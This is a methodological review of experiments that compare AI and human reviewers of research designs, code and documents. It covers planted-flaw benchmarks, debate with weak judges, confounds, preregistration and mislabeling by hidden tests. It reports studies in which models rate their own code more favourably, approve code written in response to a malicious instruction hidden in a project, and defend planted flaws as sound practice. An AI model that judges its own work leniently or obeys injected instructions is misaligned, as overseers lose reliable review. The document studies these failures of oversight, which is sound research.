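*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used edited pairs to test whether models can tell a sound machine-learning experiment from a flawed one. It started from papers chosen for talks or spotlights at three leading conferences between 2024 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the facts of one important experiment from each paper, such as the data, procedure, metrics and controls, and marked missing details as unspecified. The pipeline then turned each set of facts into a written proposal.

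Opus 4.6 made the flawed version by first planning a single flaw and then editing the proposal to introduce it. The median proposal has about 1,050 words. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text, and no edit reached 10%. The most common type of flaw is a confounded comparison, at 20.5%. Others include measuring the wrong thing and letting test data leak into training.

Models acted as gatekeepers at each stage:

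| What the gate checked | What it was meant to prevent |
| --- | --- |
| The extracted facts match the paper, and the proposal matches the facts | An "original" that nobody actually ran |
| The original is consistent and understandable by itself | Flaws or gaps that come from the rewriting |
| The edited detail really departs from the paper | An edit that happens to describe another variant in the same paper |
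| No single experiment would fit both versions | A change of wording with no practical effect |
| A reader can detect the flaw without the paper | A question that nobody could answer from the text |
| No odd wording or comment reveals the edited version | A correct choice without any judgement of the method |

Pairs that failed a gate got one repair or retry before the researchers discarded them. The final set has 1,858 pairs from 981 papers.

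In the main test, a model reads both designs and picks the one it judges sounder, once with the original first and once with it second. *Both-orders accuracy* counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the original both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Order mattered a lot for some models. Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66% of individual presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When models chose the flawed design, they had often noticed the altered detail and defended it as standard practice or a sign of rigour.

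To check the labels, people with graduate-level training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, one person per pair. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which one had the flaw. They then saw the answer and rated the pair as valid, ambiguous or invalid. They rated 166 pairs (79%) as valid. The sample contained a disproportionate number of pairs that strong models had failed, so the researchers reweighted it to match the full set and estimated that 86% of pairs were valid, with a 95% interval of 81–91%.

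Even that estimate may be somewhat generous. In the blind stage, the validators preferred the original in 123 cases and the flawed version in 73, and were unsure about 14. After seeing the explanation, they rated 46 of those 73 pairs as valid. Some validators had probably missed a real flaw, but others may have been too ready to accept the explanation.

Reviewers usually get one proposal, without a nearly identical alternative beside it. Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design in 1,000 of the pairs separately, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original a higher average score in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. Every model they tested did 4 to 19 points worse than in individual side-by-side comparisons. Which pairs a model got right in one format correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) with which it got right in the other. A reviewer that is good at choosing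 between two versions may therefore be much less useful for deciding whether to approve a single proposal.

*Tampered ML* also shows that a set can have many authors and still depend on one model. Hundreds of research teams designed the original experiments, but Opus 4.6 invented all the flaws.

### Selecting candidates by difficulty

Easy candidates do little to distinguish reviewers, because every reviewer gets them right. Ebadian and colleagues therefore removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. This makes the test harder, but it treats models in the panel differently from other models.

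Suppose reviewers A, B and C each judge 700 of 1,000 candidates correctly, and their successes are independent. The experimenter drops the 490 candidates that both A and B judged correctly. Of the remaining 510, A and B each judged 210 correctly, or 41%. C's results weren't used to decide which candidates to drop, so C still gets 70% right and appears far better than A and B, although all three have the same ability.

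The real effect is usually smaller. Models tend to fail on the same candidates, so the filter makes the set harder for C too. If A and B review the remaining candidates again, they will also get some right that they first missed by chance. Some bias remains, though, and readers can judge its direction only if they know which models were in the panel. Ebadian and colleagues do not name them. Three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) all solved 963 of the remaining pairs, so the filter didn't remove everything those three could solve.

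Filtering for difficulty also raises the share of bad labels, because a pair can seem difficult when its supposed flaw isn't a flaw. Validators accepted 93% of the pairs that all three strong models had solved, but only 66% of those that none of them had solved.

The CriticGPT project used a similar filter while creating its bugs. Contractors were asked to check that a model critic, at first ChatGPT and later an early CriticGPT, missed each bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The same process supplied the planted bugs for the evaluation, so the filter put the models, not the human reviewers, at a disadvantage. The models still caught more of these bugs than the humans did, so the filter can't explain that result. It does make the comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT harder to interpret, because contractors checked bugs against each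 model at different times.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by filtering with models that take no part in the comparison, or by keeping the easy candidates.

### Correct candidates and giveaway cues

A set that contains only faulty work can't be used to measure false alarms. Every CRBugBench task has a known bug, and the benchmark scores only whether the reviewer finds it. The best score rose from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5, but Opus 5 also wrote about 6.3 comments per review, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. When only the first comment counts, the improvement is much smaller, from 36% to 42%. The additional comments found more known bugs, but without correct candidates, the benchmark can't show how often Opus 5 would object to good code.

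When faults are planted in existing work, the unedited originals are the obvious choice for correct candidates, but they may contain faults of their own. *Tampered ML* avoids this problem because its labels require only that the original be sounder than the edited version. An experiment in which reviewers accept or reject a single candidate needs a stronger label, which the experimenter has to support with tests or expert checks of the original.

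If the experimenter edits only the faulty candidates, any trace of editing reveals which ones are faulty. Making harmless edits to the correct candidates helps to hide this difference. McAleese and colleagues checked for such traces by training models to predict whether code had been tampered with. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did steadily better. The larger models may have been better at finding the bugs themselves, but the check can't fully rule out that they used other cues.

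With natural faults, the risk is that reviewers will look up the fix, which is usually public. Yang and colleagues gave each reviewer a copy of the repository as it stood before the change under review, with all later history deleted, and restricted internet access. They didn't tell the reviewers that there was a bug. An AI-assisted check of the reviewers' logs found no cheating. However, the fix may also be in a model's training data, and these steps can't remove it from there. *Tampered ML* has the same problem with published papers, although at least some of the "memories" that models cited there were false.

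### Freezing the files and the analysis

Once the set is complete, the experimenter stores the exact bytes of every file and computes a *hash* of each. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The experimenter can recompute the hashes before each condition to confirm that all the reviewers get the same files.

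Even a small edit to a file makes it fail the hash check. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how models' behaviour changes during long coding sessions, published hashes for 15 planning documents. The author line in six of these was replaced with a placeholder for peer review, and those six copies failed the check while the other nine passed. A harness can also change files after the check by shortening long ones or adding text, so it makes sense to hash the final message each reviewer receives as well.

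The files should also record where they came from. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work, but the files contain no record of this. Song also kept no raw output from the reviews by the author model. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song couldn't confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output, so Song excluded the run.

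The last step is to choose the main comparison, define a catch, and decide how to treat refusals and failed calls, all before seeing the results. These choices can change which reviewer scores higher. In *Tampered ML*, the model Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs. It scored 79.6% on those it answered and 73.5% if refusals count as errors, while Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the whole set. An experimenter who chose the rule after seeing these numbers could put either model first. In Song's experiment, 14 reviews failed, eight of them in a single condition. Whether hiding the original request appeared to help the outside reviewers depended on how Song scored those failures.

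The strictest approach is to write down the plan before the analysis code exists. Shen and Zhong (2026), in *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries*, did this for every experiment meant to confirm a hypothesis, and recorded later corrections beside the results they affected. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the plan instead contains hashes of the finished analysis and scoring scripts, which also fixes small decisions that a written plan might leave out. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) describes a further check, in which a program reruns the analysis on the stored data and rejects the result unless it exactly matches the sealed version.

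A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when somebody made it. People can set the dates in their own repositories, so an experimenter who wants to convince others should publish the hashes, or deposit them with a third party, before the first review.

Researchers can still add analyses later if they label them. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty code repairs by models, includes a timeline that separates files frozen before the model runs from analyses added afterwards. For one part of the study, the researchers fixed in advance which quantities they would estimate, but wrote the analysis script only after the runs. They disclose this, so readers know that some smaller choices were still open when the data came in.

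## Changing the reviewer and nothing else

With the files frozen, an experimenter can send the same candidates to two reviewers and compare the verdicts. If the scores differ by more than chance, the difference must come from the reviewers. But a reviewer has many parts: the model or person, the conversation that preceded the review, the information supplied with the work, the instructions, the tools, the assigned role and the number of calls. Fixing the candidates doesn't show which of these caused the difference. If model A in a coding agent beats model B in a chat window, A may be the better reviewer, or it may have done better because the agent let it run the code.

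A team choosing between two finished products can compare them as whole packages, but a team deciding whether to pay for a second model or just rewrite its prompt needs conditions that differ in only one part. Testing every combination of seven parts with two settings each takes 2⁷ = 128 conditions. Changing one part at a time from a common baseline takes only eight, but it can't show whether the effect of one part depends on another. A practical compromise is to test every combination of two or three parts and hold the rest constant.

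### A grid of models and information

Song's study of cross-model review, a single-author preprint from October 2026, uses such a grid. In each of ten conditions, a reviewer went through the same 30 pieces of work three times, which makes 900 sessions. The work consists of ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors in total. In eight of the conditions, the reviewer started a fresh session and saw either the work alone or the work together with the request that had produced it. These are the average F1 scores:

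| Reviewer in a fresh session | Request and work | Work only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |

The scores are low partly because correct remarks about unplanted faults counted as false alarms.

Moving down a column changes the model, and moving across a row changes the information. Moving diagonally changes both. GPT-5.4 with the request scored 3.7 points higher than the author model without it. Passing through the top-left cell splits this difference into a model effect and an information effect:

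32.3 − 28.6 = (32.3 − 23.8) + (23.8 − 28.6) = 8.5 − 4.8

The path through the bottom-right cell gives 3.5 points for the model and 0.2 for the information. GPT-5.4's advantage is therefore 8.5 points when both models see the request and 3.5 when neither does. This pattern may be noise, because the 3.5-point difference isn't statistically significant and Song didn't test the 8.5-point difference for significance.

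An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Removing the request barely changed GPT-5.4's overall score, but its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on scripts. Song gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures.

In the two remaining conditions, the author model reviewed its work in the same conversation in which it had written it. It scored 27.1% on the first review and 21.7% when asked to look again. A fresh session without the request scored 1.5 points higher than the first review, but this comparison removes both the conversation and the request. The fresh session with the request splits the comparison into two steps. Removing the conversation but keeping the request lowered the score by 3.3 points, and then removing the request raised it by 4.8. The second change isn't significant either, and the first also made the model a sub-agent, which may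 have affected its review. Such differences are easy to lose track of, and Song mislabeled both of the author model's fresh-session conditions in the first version of the preprint.

Song's audit excluded one run of these reviews and 14 failed calls, leaving 856 sessions. Without that run, the score for review in the original conversation rose from 24.5% to 27.1%, so the apparent benefit of a fresh session fell from 4.1 points to 1.5. Song treats the other 330 sessions with the author model as unverified.

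Some parts of the reviewer still changed along with the model. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding agent that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer key, but that doesn't rule out access to it. Song also collected the author model's reviews before the others. For each outside call, Song recorded which model was requested but not which version the provider ran.

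### Adding a second model

A team may want to add a reviewer instead of replacing one. In the first run, the author model matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common. Together they matched 85 (56 + 64 − 35), or 56.7%. Two reviews by the author model together matched 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14.0 points has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22.0 (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). In all these reviews, the reviewer worked in a fresh session and saw only the work.

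Much of this gain may reflect GPT-5.4's ability. A single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as two author-model reviews combined. On the 29 pieces of work without a failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82. The 4.1-point difference is not significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). About 10 of the original 14 points could therefore come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from mixing models.

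Song acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate a reviewer's independence from its capability. Separating the two would require outside reviewers about as capable as the author model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a different model from the author, but it did no better than the author model did in a fresh session.

The overlap is also larger than one would expect from two independent reviewers. If each reviewer's chance of catching an error didn't depend on whether the other caught it, the mixed pair should have caught about 96 errors between them, not 85. The two models differ in which errors they miss, but some errors seem to be hard for both.

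The headline figure of 56.7% uses the best of the author model's three runs, which matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Still, across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors, while pairs of author-model reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair did better than the best same-model pair, although these combinations reuse the same few runs.

Two results suggest that the gain won't always be as large. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 points. Song also repeated the two-review comparison on published outputs from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in model answers, and the mixed pair caught only 0.5 points more than two same-model reviews (95% interval −1.2 to 2.2). Those outputs come from older models, and each answer gets a yes-or-no verdict, so this result doesn't refute the main one.

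For a single review, the better reviewer may depend on the kind of work. When reviewers saw only the work, the author model scored 40.7% on code and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%. On tutorials, the author model scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%.

### Giving the reviewer the conversation

Farrag's experiment with design documents (November 2026) tests the effect of information more directly. Its subject is Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, a workflow for writing software designs. One session, the elephant, develops the design in a long conversation with a person. Fresh sessions, the goldfish, then review the document without seeing that conversation. They are a good test of whether the document is clear, but may lack information about what the people involved had agreed.

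Farrag had a model plant nine defects in each of the 47 documents, three of each kind. The first kind left out a decision made in the conversation. The second contradicted a requirement stated only in the conversation. For example, a developer asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specified five minutes. The third kind was a contradiction, wrong fact or missing failure case that a reader could find in the document itself. A separate model session wrote the conversations.

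The table shows the catch rates. In the first two columns, one Opus reviewer examined each document three times. In the third, Google's tool used the same model in five review stages and saw only the document.

| Defect | Document and conversation | Document only | Five-stage review, document only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted decision | 94.8% (401/423) | 62.4% (264/423) | 53.9% (76/141) |
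| Conflict with the conversation | 98.3% (416/423) | 0.2% (1/423) | 1.4% (2/141) |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% (370/423) | 88.4% (374/423) | 79.4% (112/141) |

The gap in the second row is huge by design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that test reviewers could spot without the conversation. The near-zero score shows only that this filter worked.

The first row is more informative, because Farrag didn't filter the omitted decisions this way. Reviewers without the conversation still caught 62.4% of them, since an omission can leave a clue. If a design requires event logging but doesn't say how to keep tests from writing to disk, a careful reader may ask about it. After correcting for measured errors in the model judges that scored the reviews, Farrag estimated that access to the conversation raised the catch rate by 32.6 percentage points (98.33% interval 23.6 to 41.4). On defects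 visible in the document, reviewers with and without the conversation performed equivalently, within a 15-point margin Farrag had set in advance.

However, the prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, so the first two columns differ both in what the reviewer knew and in whether it was told it had taken part in the discussion. Farrag acknowledges this. A further condition could have separated these two differences by presenting the same conversation as somebody else's.

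The information probably explains most of the gain on omitted decisions, because a reviewer with the conversation can check each agreement against the document. The framing could have made the reviewer more lenient. A more lenient reviewer might miss more of the visible defects, but the reviewer with the conversation caught almost as many as the one without it. This doesn't rule out leniency, because the extra information might have offset some of it.

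The length of the conversation seems to matter less. The main conversations had about 1,800 to 2,400 words. Farrag extended the conversations for 15 documents to about 10,000 to 11,000 words while keeping the relevant agreements, and reviewers still caught 124 of 135 omitted decisions (92%). That was 4.4 points lower than with the short versions (95% interval: 11.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher).

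In the comparison between one review and five stages, both conditions used Opus and the document alone, but the single reviewer's instructions named the kinds of defect to look for. When Farrag removed that list and ran the single reviewer again, it caught 62.9% of the omitted decisions and 84.4% of the visible defects, so the list doesn't seem to explain the single reviewer's advantage. But this run came about a week later, with a newer release of the Claude Code agent, and Farrag didn't rerun the five-stage review alongside it. A change in the software could have masked part of the effect of removing the list.

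Farrag also ran the five stages with a different model, MiMo, in different agent software. This version caught 47.3% of all planted defects, and the Opus version caught 44.9%. The model, the software and the way it launched the individual reviewers all changed at once, so nobody can attribute the small difference to any one of them.

### Adding a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a weaker model judges whether a stronger model's answer is correct. The tasks are 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its own answer. The debate condition adds a second copy of the stronger model as a critic, which decides whether it agrees with the answer. Both copies then argue their positions to the judge.

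According to the appendix of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the researchers held the initial answers fixed across conditions for each model and task, so the judge saw the same answers in both conditions. This matters because a model can give a different answer each time it attempts a task.

Debate still changes more than the presence of a critic, because the first model's later speeches can respond to the critic's. The researchers therefore also compared two simpler conditions. In one, the judge sees only the problem and the answer. In the other, it also sees the critic's first message. The last two columns below show the change in macro-F1, in percentage points:

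| Stronger model / judge | Task | Share solved alone | Debate minus consultancy | Effect of the critic's first message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
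| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The effects are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two. In the three successful pairings, the judge did about as well with the critic's first message alone as with the full debate, and reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The later rounds could still matter when researchers use debate to train models, which this experiment didn't test.

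*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case from their experiment where the critic helped. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s, and to recognise when this was impossible. It treated only totals below n as too small, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge traced the program on the sample inputs and accepted it. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing input, the judge worked through that input and rejected the program.

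In another case, a gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was 0. The judge answered with a table of checks that listed a special rule for n = 0. The program had no such rule, so the judge had dismissed the objection without checking the code.

The researchers think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. A gap in problem-solving ability isn't enough, since the larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing had almost the same gap in the share of problems solved alone, but only the Qwen judge benefited. In the transcripts reviewed, gpt-oss judges did their own checks in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one. The experiment can't show that both conditions are necessary, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the two where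 debate didn't help.

The successful judges may also have added little. With a critic present, their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. In a June 2026 revision of the post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judges are probably often just approving what the critic says. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, though the critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems. Experiments meant to measure the judge's contribution should report the critic's verdict alone as another condition.

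### Changing the judge but not the transcript

The researchers also gave stored transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, and tried simpler instructions for both judges. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the first model's defence and to work through an independent check. The simpler version left these demands out. The answers and all the arguments stayed the same, so the resulting grid changes only the judge and its instructions. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, and the last column uses unrounded scores:

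| Judge and instructions | Answer only | With critic's first message | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 84.7 | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 84.7 | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 |

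Debate scored 83–85% in every row. The gap shrank because the baseline improved, and in the last row the gap is no longer significant (p = 0.12). About half of the original 14-point advantage came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at reviewing without a critic. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They didn't try the simpler instructions on the puzzle pairings, so it is unclear whether those gains would also shrink.

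Simpler instructions aren't better for every model, since they lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in all four conditions. In debate, the software could also read fewer of the judge's verdicts (87%, down from over 99%), so at least part of the decline may be a formatting problem.

A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because debate splits the judge's verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate also raised ordinary accuracy by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. The two puzzle pairings gained 13 to 14 points of balanced accuracy. The improvement therefore isn't just a product of the metric, though its size depends on the metric used.

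The revised post also added mathematics problems, where the conclusion depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0% macro-F1 when it saw only the answer, 74.6% with debate, and 68.2% with consultancy. Debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score.

### The same work in different words

A reviewer's verdict can also depend on how the prompt presents the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judge an action, such as writing a code patch or sending an email, more favorably when the conversation makes it look like their own.

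Chat models receive a conversation as a sequence of turns, each labeled as the user's or the model's. In the baseline condition, the user supplies a patch in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In a second condition, the same patch appears as the model's own previous turn before the user asks for the rating. In a third, the model writes a patch and rates it in one response. The researchers saved these patches so they could show them again in the other formats.

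GPT-5 was worse at distinguishing its patches that passed the tests from those that failed when the patches were presented as its own. The researchers measured this with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of correct ones. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code written in response to a malicious instruction hidden in the project.

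Telling the model who wrote the patch doesn't create the bias on its own. The researchers presented insecure patches in a user turn and said that the model had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. A model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Changing the neutral wording of the baseline also made only minor differences.

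Another control had models rate both their own patches and those of other models. If the baseline wording were just harsher, moving a patch to the model's own turn should raise its rating no matter who wrote it. With code, ratings rose mainly for patches the model had written. This makes generic wording an unlikely explanation, though the self-attributed format also shifted ratings in 200 fixed computer-use scenarios that the models hadn't produced.

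One of the paper's comparisons is harder to interpret because it changes both the rating model and whether that model is rating its own code. It compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's code, and Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format. The larger comparison, in which several models rate one another's patches, is better evidence that authorship matters.

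These findings suggest that the document's supposed authorship may have had little effect on Farrag's reviewer, which hadn't written the document or taken part in the conversation. But Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, not whether a reviewer lists a particular defect. Song's reviewer did work in the conversation where it had written the material, and it scored only slightly below a fresh session, but those two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the request.

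Asking for a different kind of reply can also change a verdict. In *Are LLMs reliable code reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had models judge code against its requirements. According to Farrag's summary, such reviewers can reject correct code, and Jin and Chen used executable checks to investigate these verdicts. Asking the reviewer for an explanation and a fix changes how often it rejects correct code, possibly because the request suggests that something needs fixing. Comparing two models' false-alarm rates is therefore unfair if one model only has to accept or reject a patch while the other also has to propose a correction.

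### Matching the budget

A reviewer may also do better because it gets more attempts. Suppose one review has a catch rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. If a team runs two independent reviews and rejects a patch if either review flags it, the catch rate rises to 1 − 0.40² = 0.84 and the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.80² = 0.36. Researchers should therefore compare any method that combines several reviews with a baseline that has a similar budget, on both catches and false alarms.

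Song gave each side of the two-review comparison two calls, but this doesn't equalise the computation, because one call may produce far more text than another. Song recorded token counts only for the Gemini models, so nobody can work out from these records which pair found more errors for the same amount of computation.

Farrag found that a single review with the document alone took about 1.8 minutes and the five-stage review about 9.0 (geometric means of elapsed time). Three single reviews together caught 54.4% of all planted defects, against 44.9% for the five-stage review, and took less machine time on average (5.8 minutes against 9.4). But they also gave the developer much more to read, with about 69 remarks per document before anyone removed duplicates, compared with 21 in the five-stage report.

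To test whether more text from the stronger model would help without a critic, the researchers in the debate experiment added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. On code, macro-F1 rose 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing (p = 0.24) and fell 5.6 points for the smaller one (p = 0.003). Extra advocacy apparently isn't a reliable substitute for criticism. But the second consultant's answers also changed the set of candidates the judge assessed. A cleaner test would use the critic's budget to have the judge review the original answer more times.

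### A checklist for comparing reviewers

- Write down every part of both reviewers, including software and role. If two parts differ, add a condition that changes only one of them.
- Give both reviewers the same information in the same format, unless information is what the experiment is testing. Save the complete message each one receives.
- Ask both for the same kind of reply, and try more than one wording for each condition. Otherwise a poor prompt can make the baseline look weak.
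- Match the number of calls or the amount of computation, and say which. Report tokens, elapsed time and the number of remarks as well.
- Run all the conditions over the same dates in random order. If a new condition comes later, rerun one of the old ones beside it.
- Record the model version the provider reports, the settings and the version of any agent software. Keep the raw output and every failed call.
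- Include the simplest alternatives, such as a judge who sees only the answer and, when there is a critic, the critic's own verdict.

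## How hidden tests mislabel candidates

When the candidates are code, the label usually comes from *hidden tests*, executable checks that neither the candidate's author nor the reviewer sees. The experimenter applies a patch to a clean copy of the project, runs the tests, and labels the patch "correct" if they all pass or "faulty" if any fail.

Hidden tests are normally of two kinds. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass once the experimenter applies the *reference solution*, usually the fix that the project's own developers accepted. They check whether a patch solves the reported problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after, and check whether the patch breaks anything else. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues, takes its fail-to-pass tests from the pull request that fixed each issue. The developer who wrote those tests wanted to confirm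 one particular fix and had no reason to consider other ways to solve the problem.

The Django task from Guo and colleagues' experiment shows how hidden tests can mislabel candidates. The `isnull` lookup has to reject every value other than true and false. The table lists five ways to write that check and four invented tests. Every version except the reference solution words the error message in its own way.

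| The check accepts a value if | Really correct? | Rejects "yes" | Rejects 1 | Accepts `True` | Message matches the reference exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `isinstance(value, bool)` (reference) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `value is True or value is False` | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| `value in (True, False)` | No | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| `not isinstance(value, str)` | No | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
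| never | No | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The "yes" test alone would label all five versions correct, even the one that rejects everything. Adding the tests for 1 and `True` gives every version the right label. Adding the message test as well mislabels a correct version, `value is True or value is False`, as faulty.

If the candidates are fixed and the tests always give the same result, an extra test can remove candidates from the set labeled correct but can't add any. It can catch faulty candidates that the existing tests accept, but it can't restore a good candidate they reject, and it may reject more good ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, call a patch *plausible* if it passes a given set of tests, to distinguish passing those tests from being correct.

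Wrong labels lead to wrong scores for reviewers. If the tests never try 1, a reviewer who points out that `value in (True, False)` accepts 1 is scored as having raised a false alarm.

### Missing cases

In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) built a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common programming languages. They repaired many flawed tasks instead of discarding them, so the paper has before-and-after versions of the same tests.

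One task from the Cardano ledger codebase was to remove declarations called `NoThunks` instances from error types throughout the code. A patch by Claude Opus 5.5 removed many of them but left five in one part of the protocol code. The patch passed the original tests because they checked only five error types in another part, plus one control case. The repaired tests cover 74 cases, and the same patch fails only the five that check for the instances it left in place.

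That patch clearly didn't do what the task asked, but other missing cases are more debatable. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, and the reference solution converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test tried only a password that was already a string. The researchers added a test with other types of value, and 25 patches without the conversion failed it.

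They count all 25 as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-string passwords. If Django's developers never promised to support integer passwords, the new test is too strict and the original one was fine. Someone has to decide what the code should accept before calling the case missing.

### Tests tied to one solution

One task in *Longtail-SWE* involved software that requires every module to supply a description. The software already accepted descriptions as lists of characters, the form Erlang uses, and the task was to make it also accept binary strings, the form Elixir uses. Opus 5.5 wrote three patches that did this and left the handling of the old form unchanged. The reference solution also converted old descriptions to the new form, and the tests checked for the conversion, so all three patches failed.

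The repaired tests still require the software to preserve an Elixir description exactly, but for an Erlang description they check only that the software processes it successfully. All three patches now pass unchanged.

Hidden tests can reject a patch over a very small detail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task about restoring the `maxlength` attribute of a login field. The test required `widget.attrs['maxlength']` to equal the integer 255. Some patches failed because they stored the string `'255'`, even though it produces the same web page.

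### Requirements missing from the task

Some tests check behaviour that the task text doesn't mention. In one task, based on a Django issue, the template filter `add` had to join an ordinary string to a "lazy" one, whose value Django computes only when needed. One of the tests adds two lazy integers with `+`, outside the filter. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a fix inside the filter solves the reported problem but fails this test.

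An experimenter can repair such a task by loosening the tests or by adding the missing requirements to the description. For a task that involved merging two statistical summaries in a Julia package, Dobrovolskii and colleagues added the requirements, which lengthened the description from 68 words to 401. The tests covered details such as which value to keep when both summaries contain the same statistic.

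Rewriting a task's description doesn't work for stored candidates, because they were written without the new requirements. Dobrovolskii and colleagues therefore regraded old patches after changing only the tests, but reran the coding agents after changing a description. An experimenter with a fixed candidate set has to loosen the tests, collect new candidates or drop the task.

### A reference solution that doesn't fit the task

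Experimenters usually check new tests by confirming that the reference solution passes them. This guarantees that the tests agree with the reference solution, even if that solution is wrong.

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, used to store its data in a folder directly under the user's home directory. The task was to make it follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share/` instead, as requested in an issue. The reference solution put the data in the user's cache directory, and the test required that location. None of the 30 best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard passed, but all 30 patches passed when Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the test to accept other sensible locations.

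A reviewer who has only the issue would be right to accept a patch that uses the folder named in it, though the developers may have had good reasons to prefer the cache directory. The original test would mark that reviewer wrong all 30 times.

### Unstable tests and broken environments

A test can also give different results for the same patch. For example, `assert list({"red", "blue"}) == ["red", "blue"]` turns an unordered set into a list and checks for a particular order. Python normally randomises string hashing each time it starts, so the order, and therefore the label, can change from one run to the next.

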